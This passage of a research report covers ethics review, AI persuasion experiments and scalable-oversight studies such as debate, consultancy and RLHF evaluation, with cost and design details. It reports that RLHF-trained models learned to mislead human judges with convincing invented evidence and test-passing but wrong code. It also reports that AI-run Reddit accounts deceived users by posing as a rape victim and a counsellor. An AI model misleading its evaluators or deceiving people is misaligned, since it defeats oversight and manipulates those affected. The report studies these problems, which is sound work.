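Expedited review at Michigan would take up 36% of a three-month thesis. This comparison is partly hypothetical because the three-month theses at Augsburg and Basel are outside the US system. It applies more directly to an American student with a one-semester project.

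Few students are likely to need full board review, the slowest route. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), students lead 338 of the 728 active studies. According to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), 67% of reviews were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% went to the full board. Exempt and expedited reviews took an average of 12.5 working days.

### Waiting, paperwork and caution

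Exempt studies typically wait a week or two for review, which seems too short to deter many people. A student can write code in the meantime, or apply before the thesis officially begins. Changes to an approved study are reviewed faster. Indiana's median for amendments was between two and five days, so a student who finds faulty instructions in a pilot could correct them within a week.

The variation in waiting times is a bigger problem for planning. At Boston University, the median wait for an exempt study was 7 days, but a quarter waited more than 17 and the slowest waited 50, over half of a three-month thesis. Waits can also change from year to year. Michigan's median for expedited review rose from 18 days to 33 in a year, so a supervisor relying on the previous year's figure would have underestimated the median wait by about two weeks.

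Some of the wait for approval comes from paperwork. At Northcentral University, an online institution where most applicants to the review board were students, the average time to approve a student's study fell from 65 days to 8. In *IRB Reduces Student Study Review Time from 65 Days to 8 Days*, Young (2021) attributes the drop to a new process built around short classes on writing consent letters and applications. The numbers were unpublished and came from the board's own director, and the university made several changes at once. Still, the drop suggests that many students had been waiting because their applications were poor.

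Boston's survey of lead researchers also found more dissatisfaction with the paperwork than with the review time. About 9% of responses rated the review time unacceptable, while 18% disagreed that the submission software was easy to use. But the survey covers only researchers who had completed the process, so it leaves out anyone the process had deterred.

Researchers who are unsure whether the rules apply can wait almost as long for a ruling as for an exemption. At Michigan, a ruling that a study needed no review took a median of 8 days, compared with 10.5 for an exemption. A cautious student who asked for a ruling on an image-labelling project would therefore save very little time, even if the annotators weren't subjects.

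The wish to stay exempt is probably the most important influence on study design. Moving from exempt to expedited review adds 8 days by the AAHRPP medians and more than 22 days at Michigan. A student could avoid this delay by cutting a month of chatbot use to one session or by replacing upsetting answers with bland ones. The large share of exempt studies at UCCS could mean that researchers often make such changes, or that most of them planned harmless studies from the start.

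Shmueli and colleagues warn that treating all crowdworkers as subjects might have a "chilling effect" on universities and put them at a disadvantage to companies, but they don't measure such an effect. Direct evidence is missing because approval statistics leave out abandoned designs. It would be useful to know whether students at Northcentral proposed longer or riskier studies once review took eight days.

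### What annotators need protection from

Annotation can be unpleasant work. Shmueli and colleagues describe annotators of broadcast news who reported intense irritation and nightmares about the task. Their employer then arranged activities to relieve stress. Tasks in feedback research can be worse. In one chatbot study, crowdworkers had to provoke the model into giving unsafe answers, which meant writing offensive text and reading the replies.

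Annotators can also lose their privacy. Amazon uses a worker's Mechanical Turk ID elsewhere on its site, so searching for the ID can turn up the worker's product reviews and reveal who they are. One paper printed workers' IDs in a figure. Many workers live in poorer countries and may not feel able to turn down an upsetting task.

Review gives someone outside the project a chance to notice such problems before they hurt anyone. It also makes researchers explain the study to participants, who can then refuse. The US system grew out of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left 399 Black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease developed, even after a treatment became available. People who compare chatbot responses for a study also depend on the researchers to tell them what they are agreeing to, though the risks are far smaller.

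Kaushik and colleagues don't think every annotator should be classed as a research subject. They argue that labour and workplace safety rules should protect annotators who are really workers. A student who hires people to read violent text may therefore need no ethics approval but still owes them warnings and decent conditions.

### Europe and private companies

Many countries have modelled their rules on the American ones, but procedures differ. Under Finnish rules, Kompatscher's two-hour sessions needed no formal review, whereas a US university would have asked for at least a ruling that they were exempt. At the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, a committee examines studies, but its recommendations have no legal force. These two examples don't show what is typical in Europe.

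The Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal money or agree to follow it. A company that does neither can study its users without a board's approval, though some companies have internal committees and other laws still apply. In 2014, Facebook was criticized for secretly changing people's news feeds to test the effect on their moods. It later admitted that it had conducted the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

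### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A study planned at Zurich shows what can happen when a committee only gives advice. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their view. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI would be outside the laboratory, with people who didn't know they were in a study. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the experiment.

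From November 2024 to March 2025, accounts run mostly by AI replied to 1,061 posts. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts and another language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, a form of best-of-*n* sampling with a simulated annotator. Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a model first inferred the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A third set came from a model fine-tuned on earlier comments that had earned deltas, so forum members' past judgements served as training data.

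| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human members | 3% |
| AI fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% |
| AI given only the post | 17% |
| AI given the post and a personal profile | 18% |

These rates are uncertain because the researchers discarded every post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. The rates would be too high if writers who disliked the replies deleted their posts more often. The most intrusive part of the experiment, basing replies on personal profiles, also achieved little, since any improvement could be explained by chance.

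The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. They instead broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and told nobody about the experiment until the end. They also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

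The forum's moderators found the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they apologised for breaking the rules but argued the subject was important enough to justify it.

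Responsibility for the experiment remains unclear. The university says it is not responsible because the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Yet the moderators say the faculty's committee formally warned the principal investigator. The committee also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the committee announced stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before experiments.

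The reviewers identified two of the main faults months in advance but could not make the researchers correct them. A US review board could not have exempted the study, because nobody had agreed to take part. It could have withheld approval until the researchers changed the plan, but even a binding decision might not have stopped someone who had left the university.

Some of the harm would have been hard for any committee to predict. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a therapist or an abuse victim. She thinks research without consent can be acceptable if the risk is low, no other method would work, the knowledge is worth it, and the researchers afterwards tell participants and let them withdraw their data. She would also have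 required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils.

### Other ways to study persuasion

OpenAI used material downloaded from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were. The moderators did not object, because the company did not experiment on people who hadn't consented. But OpenAI could not find out whether the original posters would have changed their minds. The Zurich researchers could measure that, at least by the deltas people awarded, but they deceived those people to do it.

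Studying old posts avoids deception but can still upset people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) describes a paper on such posts. Its authors said they had ethical approval, but they retracted it after complaints and apologised for distressing the community.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 participants a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

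A single open conversation about economic policy would probably qualify for the exemption as a benign behavioural intervention, but eight weeks of hidden persuasion could not. A researcher who ran only the exempt study would have measured an effect about ten times as large as that of the hidden persuasion, and might have greatly overestimated how persuasive everyday chatbots are.

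## Experiments on whether people can judge answers they cannot check

A persuasive answer can also mislead the annotators who help train a model. If they approve a false answer because it sounds right, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes the policy produce more of them. If annotators catch every obvious mistake but only half of the subtle ones, training will discourage the obvious mistakes far more strongly, and the remaining errors will mostly be subtle.

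Scalable oversight methods help people supervise work they could not reliably judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable person decides which is right. If refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, a model trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. Debate's success depends on people as well as models, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for experiments on how people reason and judge.

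### Debates about stories the judge could not read

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but a judge can't work out alone. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories, each about 28,000 characters long. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. General knowledge was little help with fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

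The researchers, all at New York University (NYU), gave each debater one of two answers to defend. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns with the judge. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer and decided when to end the debate.

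One question was why a Russian spy had sold small arms to two Cubans. The first debater argued that the spy wanted someone to take the blame for his own plans, and the second that he wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge leaned towards the second answer after the opening statements, but was 60% sure of the first after another exchange. The first debater then quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended 99% sure of the first answer, which was correct. A judge who discussed the same question with a single adviser, assigned to argue for the wrong answer, did not reach the right one.

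Judges competed for the best average score on a leaderboard. Their score for each session was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and *t* is how many times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended 90% sure of the right answer scored −0.25. Ending 90% sure of the wrong answer instead scored −3.42, and calling it 50–50 at the start scored −1. The formula therefore rewarded judges for admitting doubt and for finishing quickly.

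Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where an annotator deals with one model and can't tell whether to trust it. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

| Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average score |
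|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Only judges of human debates scored better on average than −1, the score they could have got by declaring a tie at once. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right in 87% of sessions when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and in 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its arguments for wrong answers were noticeably weak. The GPT-4 results are therefore weak evidence about models that can argue well for either side.

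The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). Even if the true gap is ten points, a study with this many sessions would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 256 sessions of each kind, by the standard approximation.

### Nearly a year of work

The nineteen people who argued and judged were twelve undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six researchers on the project, and a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal reasoning. All were university employees at the time. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, but don't report the rate, so the cost is unknown.

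One master's student could not have done this in six months. The researchers ran pilots in autumn 2022, collected data from February to August 2023, and needed nearly a year to get from the first pilot to final results. They had to build a debate website, hire and train debaters, and meet regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They devised the consultancy comparison only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July. A student who started with the pilots would probably have had to submit before June, with an accuracy figure for debate but no consultancy results to compare it with.

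The group could also learn from two unsuccessful 2022 studies that Samuel Bowman, a co-author, had worked on, in which shorter debates didn't significantly help judges. Judges in those studies had 90 seconds to skim the story, and debaters had little or no chance to answer criticism. If either study had been a thesis, the student would have graduated with a negative result, leaving someone else to find out whether the idea or the design was at fault.

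This is good evidence that project length limits what one student can finish, but it doesn't show that students want to study such questions and give them up for lack of time. A student could also have contributed a part, for example by analysing the judges' errors. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. A thesis could use the group's published software to test whether requiring a second round helps.

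### Replacing the debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the stories and the human judges but had language models debate. For each argument, one model wrote 16 versions and another picked the most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation company, and kept the 21 who agreed best with others and explained their decisions well. They also had language models judge the same kinds of session.

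| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The debaters were models that argued better than GPT-4 had in the NYU study, and human judges were again ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Using models also made the experiment much faster. The 21 judges gave 953 final verdicts in four weeks, or about 240 a week, compared with roughly 15 sessions a week at NYU. In one version of the experiment, judges read a finished debate, so they didn't need to coordinate with anyone. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate.

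The study was still expensive. The judges worked for more than 1,000 hours at about $35 an hour, which comes to at least $35,000, or more than $5 per verdict. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers cost 30 cents per comparison. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts, but only 953 of them (15%) came from the final test. The rest came from earlier stages, including five weeks in which the researchers revised the design. A student who could pay for only 953 verdicts could have covered the final test but not the earlier stages needed to make it worth running.

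Khan led the project with doctoral funding linked to University College London. Anthropic provided additional funding, OpenAI's academic programme gave support, and a fellowship programme paid two of his co-authors for part of the work. A doctoral student could therefore lead a large study with human judges, given several years, experienced colleagues and outside funding.

### Replacing the judges

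Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models instead of people as judges "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". University researchers give the same reasons, but Google could easily have paid for a study like Khan's.

Without human judges, Kenton and colleagues could test nine kinds of question instead of one, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They made about five million calls to language models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant was wrong half the time. A judge might do just as well by answering without the advice.

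On reading tasks with a hidden text, debate beat direct answers from a judge who hadn't seen the text, but it had little or no advantage on most other tasks. When the text is hidden, debaters can quote from it, and a single quotation can settle the question. In mathematics, the judge can already see the whole problem but lacks the skill to solve it, so quoting the problem doesn't help. The successes with human judges may therefore depend on the stories being hidden. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot.

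Kenton and colleagues used models as judges, so their results don't show whether people would also gain so little from debates about mathematics. They suspect that the models were at a disadvantage, because developers train them to answer questions directly and seldom to weigh two opposing arguments. They suggest comparing the results with those of human judges.

The earlier results give good reason to make that comparison. In Khan's experiment, debate beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by only 10 with people. A researcher who used only models would have thought debate more than twice as valuable as it was for people. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), Michael explains that the model judge was far too trusting and sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Since the consultant is right in half the sessions, the accuracy of such a judge is

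$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

which is no better than a coin toss, however good or bad the advice. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024), Michael and others corrected this by training a better-calibrated judge. They then trained debaters with a version of DPO and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. But the judge was again a model, and the questions were again about hidden stories.

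Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary chatbot does. The model judges accepted its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. Training on these judgments would reinforce the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers. In debates where one side could choose its answer, the judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice.

### When training makes errors harder to spot

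None of these experiments with human judges trained a model on the judges' verdicts, so they couldn't show how RLHF changes the answers people have to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers before and after RLHF. The team came from Tsinghua, Berkeley, NYU, George Washington University and Anthropic.

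In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a website for freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes per question, could consult the passage, and was paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The whole study took 150 hours of participants' time.

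For the reading task, the researchers trained two policies with different reward models. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts in Khan's experiments, and the other on general preference comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For programming, they used a simulated annotator. In a pilot, the students wrote about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This rule agreed with the students (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.63).

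| Task and source of reward | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts from Khan's experiments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the policies' accuracy, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward model, participants judged answers wrongly more than half the time. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the policies were trained, and spending slightly longer checking the trained policies' programs.

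Participants' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

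### Did the experiment exaggerate the effect?

One objection is that three minutes isn't enough. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take about 15 minutes to read. The dataset's correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers could judge these questions. Wen and colleagues reply that annotators are often in a hurry and that public ratings often come from untrained users who spend about a minute on each rating. The limit was realistic for that kind of work, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with more time. The researchers suggest testing people of different abilities.

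The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. During training on the reading task, Wen's software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the story. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, a persuasive guess was the best available strategy.

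Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original training with the general reward model. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study, and the policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B. They then switched to a newer model with 8 billion parameters, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or its prompts, not only on the missing text.

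In response, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed reward models as a deliberate design choice. They argued that hurried annotators can't check a long article either, and that common training software shortens texts in the same way. They never rewarded deception directly. They had also trained policies on true correctness, and these became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect.

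Their defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Researchers worry about scalable oversight because a model may have knowledge that the people judging it lack. In this reading task, the model had less information than the participants, who had the whole passage, while it had learned from fragments. The study shows that a badly informed model can learn to mislead hurried readers, but it is weaker evidence about what a well-informed model would learn. This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the software cut only about a third of the problem descriptions, but that result comes from ten students and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

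The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the better-trained policy. Chandna and colleagues blame a tight academic computing budget for some of the gaps in their work. Each run took eight A100 processors about three days, they could do only one at a time, and they often waited days for access. Limited computing power therefore slowed even the checking of a published result. At the $1.86 per processor-hour that Khandelwal and colleagues report, a run would cost about $1,070. The missing human test would have cost about the same, since collecting 500 new verdicts at Wen's rates would have cost between $750 and $1,500.

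### Debate and assisted rating in 2026

The NYU researchers had pointed out that their judges started with no opinion, whereas real annotators often have one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the newest experiment with human judges, addresses this gap by testing people who already held beliefs about the answer. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), and those who had been less confident gained more. Weaker AI judges didn't benefit, so an experiment that used only models as judges, as Kenton and colleagues did, would have missed the improvement.

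People still got more than four in ten answers wrong. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so it provides no evidence of a real improvement.

Other recent work treats debate mainly as a way to produce training labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives better rewards after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing only the answer. It also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. In that study, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

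Researchers can also give annotators an AI assistant instead of a debate. OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques for human evaluators in 2022 and to point out bugs in code in 2024. Wen and colleagues note that few studies of such help have tested it on subtle, misleading errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students checked debt-collection cases for defects that should stop a court from ruling automatically against someone who hadn't responded. Those with an AI assistant were more accurate, mostly because they followed its correct recommendations. An explicit checklist that the court doesn't normally use may also have helped the students. The researchers are planning a study too large for a thesis, in which they will work with the court for a year to see how reviewers behave once they know the assistant's strengths and weaknesses.

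A cheaper arrangement is to let a model judge the easy cases and pass the rest to people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of when a model should pass a case on, reused existing annotations. Its only new human judgements were 183 made by members of the research team. These judgements could show when the model was likely to be wrong, but not how well outside annotators would handle the difficult cases it passed on.

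Mathematical work on oversight also depends on measurements of people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees for a person who checks a model's claims step by step. Each guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check incorrectly, and someone has to measure both rates for each kind of task.

Companies may already use some of these methods without publishing the details. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. In his 2024 talk, Michael said making debate competitive would probably take the kind of investment RLHF already receives, and that places with many people and a lot of computing power might be best able to do it.

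There also seems to be no published debate experiment that pairs the strongest current models with expert human judges on problems from the experts' own field. Detecting a ten-point gap like the one at NYU would take about 512 verdicts in the final test. If each took an expert half an hour at $100 an hour, those verdicts would cost about $25,600. Khan and colleagues collected almost seven times as many verdicts overall as in their final test, and at that ratio all the verdicts would cost about $174,000.

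## Larger studies of many people: PRISM and month-long trials

Studying how preferences differ between countries, or how a month of daily conversation with a chatbot affects people, takes more participants than the few dozen judges needed to test whether a debate helps people find the right answer. Between 2023 and 2025, four projects each recruited at least 1,500 people to study such questions. University researchers worked on all four, but the roles of AI companies and government differed widely.

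### PRISM and the choice of raters

The two answers about the South African president come from the PRISM dataset. Hannah Rose Kirk (not the Kirk who studied reward over-optimisation) built it with eleven colleagues while she was a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) that most public feedback datasets gave little information about their annotators, who often came from narrow groups of crowdworkers or technology enthusiasts.

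PRISM recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The researchers matched the UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, aiming for at least 300 people in each. Most of Prolific's other workers live in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies to keep those regions from dominating. Everyone had to speak English, and the final sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

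Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a language model, then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two versions of each later reply. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so participants' pay came to about £15,750 before any platform fees. Data collection took one month.

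PRISM needed many people but no training of large models. The researchers sent prompts to 21 existing models and analysed the ratings with ordinary statistics. Meta paid for part of the project with a research grant, and Microsoft provided computing. Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation supported extra annotation through New York University. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and others gave access to their models or credits to use them. Oxford researchers led the ethics application, the data collection and the analysis. Both stages had ethics board approval.

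Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by imagining a walk from one model to another. The more often participants preferred a rival to the current model, the more likely the walk was to move to that rival next. The models where the walk spent the most time ranked highest. With random samples of 100 people, this method could barely separate the top ten models.

The ranking also depended on who took part and what they discussed. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank, and among participants in Africa, Mistral 7B rose seven. Some of these shifts may be noise, since samples of 100 gave unstable rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

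Another experiment tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. The researchers drew a group of participants at random, selected the model that group rated highest on average, and then checked how the wider population had rated it. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to select a model that other people liked less. All-male groups tended to select models that served everyone else worse. In the US sample, 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average than 100 representative participants, but that average hides the fact that non-white participants were worse off.

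Even a model chosen by a perfect sample would leave many people dissatisfied. The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% by chance. Companies have since replaced all 21 models, so the ranking is out of date. The finding that small or narrow groups can choose badly for others doesn't depend on those particular models, though the size of the effect might.

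### Community Alignment and the missing answers

Meta released Community Alignment, a much larger dataset, the year after PRISM came out. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset, which has annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons, by Meta's count | 27,172 | 233,319 |
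| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts that at least ten people judged | None | 2,582 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |

The last two rows show what researchers can do with a larger budget. When ten people judge the same answers, researchers can measure how much they disagree. In PRISM, however, participants wrote their own prompts, so two people who gave different ratings had usually seen different answers.

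Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators can't reveal a preference for an answer that nobody shows them, and this, more than size, was the reason for the new dataset. Their example is someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, religious annotators have to pick one of them, and the reward model learns nothing about what they wanted.

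To find out how common this is, Meta commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between model-written answers that the researchers had selected to cover different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. They matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

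PRISM had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues kept its prompts, had GPT-4o choose the answer closest to a given set of values, and fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on those choices. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the target values hardly more often than before. With deliberately varied answers, they beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the test doesn't show that people would notice the change. It does isolate the effect of the answers on offer, because nothing else changed. The Oxford team had chosen its participants with great care, but recruiting more people would not have fixed this problem.

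Meta's researchers needed far more resources to establish this than the PRISM team used. But any student can try the remedy, which is adding one sentence to a prompt, and the dataset is public.

### A month with ChatGPT

Neither dataset shows what happens to people who keep using a model. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this together in late 2024 and early 2025. They ran a randomised trial and analysed how ordinary users talked to ChatGPT.

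*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial in which participants used ChatGPT accounts created for the study for at least five minutes a day. A third typed, a third talked to a neutral, professional voice, and a third talked to a warmer, more expressive one. Within each group, some discussed a personal topic each day, some an impersonal one, and some whatever they liked, which made nine conditions.

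Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) met the requirements to the end. Each received $100, and these payments totaled $98,100. The study excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or sent very few messages. People who stay for a month under such rules may differ from those who leave, so the results may not apply to less committed users.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also spent less time with other people. The researchers can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the holidays may have played a part. People who used it more ended the month slightly lonelier and more dependent on it. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with 0.10 more points on a five-point scale of emotional dependence and 0.03 more on a four-point scale of loneliness. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy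 use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

The comparison between voice and text is harder to interpret than one might expect from a randomised trial. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage disappeared at high levels of use. But the voices also affected how much time people spent. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Holding time constant therefore compares people who chose similar amounts of use under different conditions, and who may have differed in other ways.

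### What OpenAI and MIT could each see

The second half of the project used data that no university could have collected. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI ran language models over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT using a pet name. To save computing, the program first applied five broad tests, such as whether a conversation suggested loneliness, and ran more specific tests only when a related broad one was positive. No person read the conversations, and OpenAI stored only the test results for the study.

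The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most rarely or never showed the emotional signs. In the top tenth, some signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. These few would barely affect an average over all users. Most trials would also largely miss them, because a random sample of 100 people might include only one or two.

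OpenAI's staff did this analysis alone. MIT researchers advised on the questions for a survey of users, which received 4,076 responses. Participants in the trial had agreed to share their conversations, and the MIT team received the text and audio after OpenAI removed personal details. The partners jointly obtained approval for the trial from WCG, a commercial review board, and registered their questions in advance. Phang and colleagues describe privacy safeguards for the platform analysis, but not board approval.

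Public accounts differ slightly on who did what in the trial. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an announcement written jointly with MIT, presents the trial as the MIT team's work. According to the paper's list of contributions, both partners designed it, ran it and analysed the results. The announcement also mentions "nearly 40 million" interactions, which is close to the paper's figure of 36 million automated classifications. One conversation could produce several of these classifications.

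The researchers published their classifier prompts, the daily topics, and the instructions that gave the voices their personalities, so another group could run a similar trial with a different chatbot. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the platform analysis in the same way. A university could apply the same classifiers to conversations that volunteers donate, but few of the heaviest users would probably volunteer.

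Phang and colleagues describe platform data as "free for platform owners" and trials as "expensive". They explain that OpenAI didn't experiment on its ordinary users because they believe people should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. That rules out an approach like the one on Reddit, so a company with hundreds of millions of users still had to recruit and pay participants, much as a university would.

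### Making a model warmer or colder

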